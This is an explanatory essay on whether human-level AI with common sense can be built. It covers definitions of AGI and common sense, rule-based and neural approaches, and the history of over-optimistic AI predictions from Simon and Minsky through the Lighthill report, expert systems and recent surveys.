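# Can a human-level AI with common sense be built? The failed predictions and the arguments for and against

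## What do human-level AI and common sense mean, and what is in dispute?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do, or learn to do, the range of mental tasks an ordinary person can. Researchers have been trying to build one since the 1950s. For most of that time their programs did well at things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and badly at things people do almost without noticing. The programs lacked what is usually called common sense, the everyday knowledge and judgment about objects, people and situations that almost every adult has and seldom states. Some critics think that a mind gets common sense from having a body, a childhood and a culture, and that no computer could acquire it. Others think computers could acquire it through better programs or more training.

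Suppose someone is sitting at a desk at home, their car is there too, and they want to get to the airport. People easily work out that they should walk to the car and drive. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, tried to write down what a machine would have to know to reach the same answer by reasoning. He needed sixteen premises in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), a paper he gave at a conference in England in December 1958. Some describe the scene, such as that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. Others are so obvious that they look odd in print. For example, if the desk is in the house and the house is in the county, then the desk is in the county. A person can drive from one place in the county to another if they are at the car. Someone who has gone to a place is then at that place. If one action leads to a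 situation in which a second action reaches the goal, then doing the two in order reaches the goal.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, thought the list of premises far too short. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he asked whether a taxi might be cheaper and whether the traveller could cancel the flight. The premises also leave out when the traveller has to be at the airport, how far away it is, and how fast the car goes. The car also needs fuel, the traveller needs the keys, and someone has to carry the suitcase from beside the desk. If a small child is asleep upstairs, the traveller can't leave until another adult comes home.

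McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, and that the small version contained all the conceptual difficulties. He also preferred general rules to stored facts because a county with a hundred places has 4,950 pairs of places, and nobody memorizes a separate sentence for each pair saying that one can drive between them.

Bar-Hillel's other worry, the relevance problem, has lasted longer. Even a machine that holds millions of everyday facts has to find the few that bear on this trip, and going through all of them would take too long. People solve this problem many times a day but cannot explain how.

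### What counts as human level

Several definitions of human-level AI are in use, and a machine can meet one but not another. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses a definition based on work. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its president believes the company has built AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

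An older definition is based on behaviour. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. If the questioner cannot tell, the machine passes. The machine can work in any way, but its builders have to hide some of its abilities, because instant answers to ten-digit multiplications would give it away.

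A third definition is based on learning. *ARC-AGI Series*, a web page from ARC Prize, which makes AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do. The reasoning is that developers can give a system almost any single skill with enough training data, so the skill alone is weak evidence of how well the system would handle something new.

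A program that learned bookkeeping from ten million ledgers, and needs millions more whenever the tax rules change, may do the job as well as a person. It would then meet a work-based definition of human-level AI, at least for that job, but not one based on learning. A bright twelve-year-old learns fast, and any questioner would take her for a person, but she cannot do most jobs. No single adult outperforms other people at most kinds of work. OpenAI's definition therefore requires more breadth than any human has, and it leaves out the many sensible things nobody is paid to do.

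Even people who agree on a definition may not accept a test of it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar interactive games. According to R&D World, ARC Prize still does not treat a top score as proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic while the real world is open-ended.

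"Human-level" also leaves open which humans an AI should be compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in culture, schooling and tools that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. That is a fair objection to using the phrase in a theorem, but people manage with vaguer standards for everyday purposes. The choice of human still affects how capable an AI must be to qualify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the definitions forecasters use, lists one that requires an AI to do the work of most professions as well as a typical human and another that compares it with experts.

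*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for human-level AI. It splits intelligence into ten abilities, mostly based on human psychological tests, and counts each for a tenth of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%, though newer models have since replaced both. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. That zero is a good reason to distrust the total, because a person who could form no new memories would have trouble holding down a job, whatever their other nine scores were. The framework also deliberately leaves out movement and touch, treating them as matters of the body rather than the mind. Some critics of AI would dispute this exclusion because they think common sense comes from the body.

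An ordinary person is a lower bar than an expert or a well-educated adult, but "or learn to do" raises it somewhat. An ordinary person who has never kept accounts can learn to, so a machine that can do only what its training covered falls short. The definition doesn't require the machine to think the way people do. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates *human-like* intelligence, which works by comparable processes, from *human-level* intelligence, which achieves comparable results, and a machine could have either without the other.

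### What common sense consists of

*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) opens with questions that sound silly because every adult knows the answers, such as whether a cut-up polyester shirt would do for a salad, or whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. People acquire some of this knowledge about physical objects very early. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the American defence research agency DARPA, describes experiments in which babies too young to talk show surprise when an object seems to break up, jump from one place to another, or move without anything touching it.

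A second part of common sense is understanding other people's minds. Davis and Marcus illustrate it with the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer finds the severed head of his horse. Viewers see at once that it is a threat, and from whom, though they met the characters only a short while before. Common sense also covers time and cause. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) gives the examples that a trip abroad takes longer than a walk, and that liquid spills if someone knocks over a full glass. It also lists social custom, such as thanking people when asking for something. Unlike the other parts, custom varies from place to place, and a child has to learn it from the people around her.

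The hardest part of common sense is recognizing what matters in the moment. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter at a party. A guest asks for wine, and the glass the robot picks up has a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour the wine. It may well have the facts about cockroaches, glasses and guests, but no instructions for waiters mention cockroaches, so the robot has to recognize for itself that those facts apply.

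Researchers disagree about whether common sense is a stock of knowledge or an ability. For McCarthy, a program has common sense if it draws, by itself, a wide enough range of immediate conclusions from what it already knows and what people tell it. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) emphasizes action, defining common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. Knowing whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear is not enough. On this account, people spend much of the day on routines, such as brushing their teeth or driving a familiar road, and they need common sense when something unusual interrupts.

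The two views can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues test common sense with questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. Common sense counts for two of their 100 points, and GPT-4 already had both. Brachman and Levesque would want to see whether the model used such knowledge when deciding how to act.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measures how widely people share common sense, using the answers of 2,046 people to a pool of 4,407 statements. Each person saw fifty statements and marked whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. Nearly half of those shown "Eighty percent of success is showing up" rejected it. A benchmark that marks one answer to such a statement as correct partly measures agreement with the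 benchmark's author. But people agreed much more often on simple, literal statements than on figures of speech, so this is less of a problem for literal questions, such as those about pins and carrots, than for proverbs.

### Written rules and learned ones

Symbolic AI, the main approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, uses programs that reason by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. In McCarthy's proposal, for example, the statements include *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)*, *at(car, home)* and *walkable(home)*. One rule says that if a place is walkable, two things are in it, and I am at the first, then I can walk to the second. The program matches the rule against the statements, fills in desk and car, and adds the statement that I can walk from the desk to the car. After more steps like this, it produces an instruction to start walking. People can read every step, but they also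 have to write every rule, which turned out to be the weak point of the approach.

A neural network has no such list. It is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the products, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The strengths start out more or less random. For each example, training compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Gunning describes work in which Facebook researchers, without giving a network any rule about balance, showed it videos of small towers of blocks, some of which fell over, until it could predict which ones would fall.

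A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each fragment of a word). The penalty in training is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next word. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7, and if *p* was 0.01, it is about 4.6. Most of the reduction in the penalty comes from learning grammar and stock phrases. But to continue a story in which someone sticks a pin into a carrot, it helps if the network tracks which of the two now has a hole. Companies usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

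Researchers disagree about how significant this is. According to Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that predicting words takes considerable knowledge of the world and opens the way to every other kind of ability. In the same article, the researcher Joscha Bach counters that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Bach is in effect using the learning definition of human level, so part of this disagreement is about what “human level” means.

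Written rules and learned connection strengths are both programs. The question of whether computers can mechanically reproduce human intelligence covers any program on a digital computer, whoever or whatever produced its rules. The objection that computers only do what a programmer tells them therefore applies at most to symbolic AI. McCarthy already knew that a machine could in theory represent any behaviour as a network of artificial nerve cells and find good behaviours by trying them out. He objected that interesting behaviours are so rare among the possibilities that they are hard to find by search.

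### Date, present ability and possibility

Arguments about AI constantly shift between three questions: when a human-level machine will arrive, what present machines can do, and whether anything rules such a machine out in principle. An answer to one often leaves the others open. Someone who expected human-level AI by 1980 was wrong about the date, but that mistake alone does not make the machine impossible. A model that fails a test this year may pass it next year. A single machine that reached human level, however, would both show what present machines can do and refute anyone who had held that no computer could reach that level.

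A sceptic may be making either of two claims. The practical claim is that human-level AI is too hard to build by known methods. It rests on facts about those methods, so a new method can overturn it. The in-principle claim is that no computer could ever be a human-level AI. Defending it requires an argument that covers programs nobody has written yet.

Within a few minutes, Bar-Hillel made both a practical objection and what sounds like an objection in principle. He called his objections to the airport example "purely technical" and said the reasoning would have to become many orders of magnitude more complex. He also doubted that a program could exist that, for any problem, divides all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant. But people cannot do this either, and he had just remarked that many of them do not always find the relevant premises. If ordinary people have common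 sense, then common sense does not require perfect sorting, and the question is whether a program can sort about as well as they do.

The idea that a mind needs a body and a childhood can likewise be read as a practical claim or an in-principle one. If a robot run by a digital computer could develop common sense by growing up among people, the idea is a demanding practical claim about the right kind of training. It is an in-principle claim only if even that robot would have to fail.

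Conscious experience is a separate matter. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious. A machine that plans the trip to the airport, copes when the flight changes and takes account of the child upstairs shows common sense in its behaviour, even if it feels nothing. The dispute over common sense is mostly about behaviour. Experience becomes relevant when an argument makes behaviour depend on it. Someone might hold, for instance, that the child upstairs matters to a traveller only because the traveller can worry, and that a machine that cannot worry will keep overlooking such things.

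## What did researchers predict, and what happened?

### Simon's predictions of 1957 and 1960

The best-known early predictions date from November 1957, when the economist Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written the speech with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. He predicted that by then a computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs within the same ten years.

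Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's evidence at length. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he had written with Newell and Clifford Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. A manufacturer used a computer to design small electric motors to customers' specifications, and other programs played fairly good checkers or rudimentary chess. Simon concluded from these examples that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. But he had no program that could do more than one of these tasks.

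By 1967 none of the four predictions had come true. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. The date for the theorem prediction depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s but was little known outside the field. By late 2026 AI systems had proved much more famous conjectures, so the prediction has now come true by any definition of "important". The music prediction has no clear date. Simon said in the speech that a competent judge had found one computer's compositions "aesthetically interesting". In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but the listeners were not a panel of critics. The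 psychology prediction failed. Many psychologists now use computer models, but they still state most of their theories in words.

Chess mattered to these researchers because they thought it would lead to everything else. Muehlhauser (2016), in a historical study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a later account that says young researchers in the 1950s and 60s believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. But the programs played by searching through moves and scoring positions, a method that Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, described in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). A program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on as far ahead as it has time for. It scores the final positions with a formula written by people who know chess, then works backwards,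 assuming that each player will always pick their best move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but this approach didn't help anyone build a machine that could plan a trip to the airport.

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon made his other famous prediction, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He went on to say that he expected humans to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. He added some kinds of problem solving that nobody had written a program for, and face-to-face services. People who quote the prediction usually leave this out. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes another passage, in which Simon lists as human advantages a brain that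 is a flexible general-purpose problem solver, the flexible use of senses and hands, and legs that can carry all this over rough ground.

Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all, but that may be too generous. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Suppose a machine does a hundred times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, but only twice as much digging. It makes sense to give machines the bookkeeping and people the digging, even though the machines are better at both. So Simon could consistently expect people to keep their jobs and machines to be able to do them. He also wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace all human functions in organizations in "much less than 25 years", according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. This was still far from possible in 1985.

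His forecast of which work would be hard to automate does look better in context, and Langlois thought in 2002 that this part had held up remarkably well. Langlois also predicted that, for economic reasons, it would continue to make sense to build machines as "idiots-savants", each very good at a narrow task. This cautious forecast has turned out badly too, since companies now sell a single language model for drafting contracts, writing programs and planning holidays.

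### Good, Minsky and a disputed quotation

Muehlhauser traces how the dates predicted by the British mathematician I. J. Good changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that it would be built within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he settled on 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them to develop the human form, so the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, and one equal to Newton only slightly more than that.

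In 1965 Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than his best guess in 1962. That range ended in 2004 without such a machine, though he may well have been right that reaching the level of a lizard was the hard part.

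Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, made less exact predictions. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but he died in 2016 without seeing it. In 1967 he said he was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by some time between 1992 and 1997, but it did not.

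The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that it would take "from three to eight years" to produce a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he was still calling the quotation made up. There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described demonstrations that never took place and contained many imaginary or out-of-context quotations. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

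Minsky later said that he and John McCarthy, whose proposal for the airport problem started this line of work, had both thought in those days that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his early views as more cautious than they were. McCarthy gave a range of "five to 500 years" in 1977, explaining that the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs. He seems to have been much more hopeful in 1963, when, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, he founded his Stanford project with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

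### What computer scientists thought in 1972

Famous people's predictions are a poor guide to what a whole field believes. In 1973, Michie published the earliest known survey, a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence on when computing systems would show adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that (the figures are rounded).

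The answers to Michie's poll were fairly cautious. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer, fifty years, was further away than the median in almost all later surveys by other people. She also counts sixty-three answers to the question, against only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection that researchers usually rely on. That collection consists of public statements, and people who expect something dramatic are more likely to make one. However, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie published very little about the poll's method, and it is unclear whether he ran it himself. The respondents also seem to have had only a few dates to choose from, so someone who thought thirty-five years may have ticked fifty.

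The fifty years ended in 2022. GPT-4, released a few months later, scored far below a well-educated adult on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. So nearly three-fifths of the respondents predicted too early a date, and the rest were right to expect a longer wait.

### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

Some well-informed people doubted the optimists from the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce later chaired the committee whose report ended the first big AI programme.

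That programme was machine translation, which the American government funded from 1954 in the hope of getting instant English versions of Russian documents. The demonstration that aroused the enthusiasm had used 49 carefully chosen sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1966 Pierce's committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It also found that no machine could translate general scientific text, and it saw no immediate prospect of one that could. The government stopped funding the research after spending about $20 million.

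The researchers had assumed that a program could translate a text without knowing anything about its subject. Michie uses a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd, then a researcher at MIT, to explain why this fails. In the first, city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate because *they* fear violence. In the second, the councilmen refuse because *they* advocate revolution. The grammar is the same, but "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. A translator into French has to choose between *ils* and *elles*, and no dictionary or rule of syntax settles the choice, so the translator needs some idea of what councils fear and why people demonstrate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that first-rate translation would need at least a primitive notion of meaning, and that this next step was formidable.

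The second setback came in Britain, where the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. After two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill (1972) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies. Robots needed enormous amounts of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart. The best chess programs played like good county club players, and masters beat them easily.

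Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *b* choices at each step and has to plan *d* steps ahead, it has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> sequences to consider. With ten choices, three steps give a thousand sequences and ten steps give ten billion. A computer ten times as fast can plan only one step further in the same time. Programs that did well in small worlds, such as a tabletop with a few coloured blocks, therefore failed when their builders tried them on anything larger.

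Michie, who was on the other side of the argument, agreed that the number of possibilities a program had to search was a problem. He illustrated it with a puzzle of McCarthy's. Take a chessboard, remove two diagonally opposite corners, and try to cover the remaining sixty-two squares exactly with thirty-one dominoes. A program that tries arrangements one after another has a vast number to get through, and on a bigger board it would never finish. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing corners are the same colour. That leaves thirty-two squares of one colour and thirty of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Once someone mentions the colours, the puzzle takes a few seconds. Researchers had no way to make a program identify the colours as the relevant fact without being told, which was the worry Bar-Hillel had raised earlier.

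Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when their builders put in a large amount of human knowledge about a narrow subject. The program DENDRAL, for example, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements because chemists had supplied it with detailed rules. A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Respected scientists wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill reported the opposite view, that it was unrealistic to expect general learning systems with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and this forecast proved more accurate. He also thought that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

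Michie gave a plausible explanation for why so many able people had misjudged the difficulty. Anyone who plays a little chess can see that grandmasters are doing something hard. But everyone is an expert at walking through a house or picking things up, having practised since infancy and forgotten learning it, so people assume these skills are as easy as they feel. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back dealt with a simple world that a few equations described completely. Michie thought it would be much harder to send a machine to the tobacconist's, because the stairs might be blocked, the front door locked or the weather foul.

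The British government stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. The US Congress restricted ARPA, the defence research agency that had funded most American AI research, to work of direct military use. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If he is right, researchers made some of the predictions partly to win funding.

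The first AI winter, as these years are often called, affected only the big laboratories. In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh counted 1,241 members of the main professional group for AI in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. He also argues that the Council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The funding cuts are therefore weak evidence about how the science was going, though none of this shows that Lighthill was wrong about the combinatorial explosion.

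### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Researchers concluded that intelligence needs knowledge, and in the late 1970s and 1980s they built it into expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor who treated blood infections, and wrote down candidate rules of the form "if these signs are present, suspect this". The engineer loaded the rules into a program that chained them together, ran it on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading advocate, believed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-level professional.

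For a while this looked profitable. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON, which started with 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into workable configurations of parts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Large companies set up AI groups, and start-ups sold them software and special computers to run it on.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that without massive public investment they would lose computing to Japan, as they had lost televisions and motorcycles. Britain began to fund AI again. In 1983 the American defence research agency, by then called DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of the goals. Its planners assumed that existing methods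 for expert systems, language and vision were good enough and mainly needed faster hardware.

An expert system had no knowledge outside its rules, so an unusual case could produce a grotesque mistake, and the system could not learn from it. People had to keep rewriting the rules as products and practices changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Most companies could not afford that, and those that had bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire specialists who were also scarce. The special computers began losing their market in 1987, when ordinary workstations became as fast and cost less. DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of that year. The Fifth Generation project wound down in the early 1990s without producing its conversational machines. Its engineers had built hardware that drew logical conclusions quickly, but it did not supply the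 everyday knowledge needed for conversation. Another project of the period, Cyc, tried to write that knowledge down.

Drew McDermott of Yale had described the collapse in advance. At a conference in 1984, he asked his colleagues to imagine that within five years the autonomous vehicles, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up had failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. He presented it as an unlikely worst case, but it was closer to what happened than most of the sincere forecasts of the previous thirty years.

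Muehlhauser thinks that people in the early 1980s mostly expected this boom to produce useful and profitable systems for narrow jobs, not human-level AI. A search for published forecasts had found only three individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three came from extrapolating computer power until it matched an estimate for the brain. They had little to do with expert systems. Some magazine writers did talk of machines with genuine intelligence, and the Japanese plan was ambitious. But by 1984 Minsky was complaining that the new systems ran on twenty-year-old techniques, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper. The collapse is good evidence that hand-written rules were expensive and brittle, but we can learn little from it about how well experts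 predict when human-level AI will arrive, because few of them were trying to.

### Predictions made since 2012

In about 2012, neural networks began to do much better than older methods at recognizing images and speech, and researchers started making bold predictions again. Some of the predictions that can now be checked gave dates that were too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

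Others were too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2021 radiologists were still in demand. In July 2020 Elon Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a month after that deadline, and also fell well short of the adult standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

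Surveys of researchers contain both kinds of error. In 2016 Grace and several colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various tasks. The typical forecast for translating languages was 2024, which was about right for the major languages. The forecast for writing high-school essays was 2026, which was too late, since ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. Grace noted in 2015 that participants in recent surveys gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It did not arrive, but someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen, so such a forecast can be judged only alongside many others.

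## Do past failed predictions show that human-level AI is still far off?

Nearly everyone who predicted a date for human-level AI in the first decades of the field chose one that was too early. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone's date, but it is much weaker evidence that human-level AI is still far off. Sceptics often draw that conclusion, inferring that today's dates are too early as well.

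Past failed predictions are some evidence that human-level AI is hard to build, because an easy machine would have been built sooner. But people will make failed predictions about any technology they badly want if it takes a long time to build or never arrives. Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2035, and that every year since 1955 someone has predicted it is twenty years away. By the start of 2015, forty of those predictions would have failed, but the one made that year would be correct, and anyone who judged it by the earlier failures would have wrongly dismissed it.

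Forecasters of self-driving cars were wrong about the date and the scale but right that people could build them. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) cites a 2016 headline that predicted ten million on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 promise of more than a million within a year. Neither came true, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

### What the collected predictions show

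Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected them by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey, so a survey of dozens of scientists counted the same as one journalist's guess.

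Predictions often differed by fifty years. The only clear pattern was that about a third of them put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 clustered in much the same way. A date about twenty years off is attractive because it is near enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

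Their most striking conclusion was that nobody could tell experts' predictions from those of non-experts. People still repeat this, but it came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. The column that the two authors seem to have used recorded how each person had arrived at the date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore end up among the non-experts. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

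| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build a general machine expect it soonest, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. They may know something the other groups don't, or perhaps only optimists take up that kind of work.

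The collection also draws heavily on a few small groups. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts by individuals and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were by futurists who had got to know each other in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. If eighteen people who talk to each other all expect AI in about twenty years, their forecasts are closer to one opinion than to eighteen. The people who searched for the predictions also had links to the futurists' circle, and Muehlhauser suspects that a search among machine-learning researchers would have produced a different set. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years may therefore be specific to these groups. This also weakens the sceptics' argument, because the long record of failure rests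 on rather few people.

There are good reasons to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be bad. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on psychological research about when experts have good judgment. Experts do well at repetitive tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every morning. But someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive makes the prediction once and may wait decades to find out whether it was right.

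The same paper separates *grind*, which is progress that comes from applying more work and money, from *insight*, which takes a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. For decades the chip industry improved its products at a steady rate because thousands of engineers were working on them. But nobody in 2014 could have given a sensible date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had then been unsolved for more than 150 years. Forecasts like Moravec's, which extrapolate computer power until it matches the brain's, treat the whole problem as grind. If it needs insight, the range of predicted dates should extend earlier as well as later, since a new idea could come next year.

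### Why people predict too early

If forecasters were just guessing, about as many should have predicted dates that were too late as too early. A sceptic therefore has to explain why the predictions tended to be too early, and Mitchell describes four fallacies that would cause this.

The oldest is the first-step fallacy, the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuous path to human-level AI, so that any improvement in a program is progress towards it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had objected to McCarthy's airport example, named the fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it well known. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Climbing brought the monkey slightly nearer the moon, but getting better at climbing would never take it there.

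Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3, all of which people described as steps towards something much more general. Deep Blue's method did not lead to a general machine, and IBM sold off most of its Watson health business in 2022. But GPT-3 now looks like a real first step. Its successors are still language models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in browsing, software engineering, science and professional work. Even early on, GPT-3 could attempt many tasks that nobody had built it for, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a mostly critical response to Mitchell, agrees that the fallacy is real. Researchers tend to fit their methods to whatever tasks the field is using as tests, so an advance looks broader than it is. They also expect progress to continue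 at the same rate when they should expect diminishing returns.

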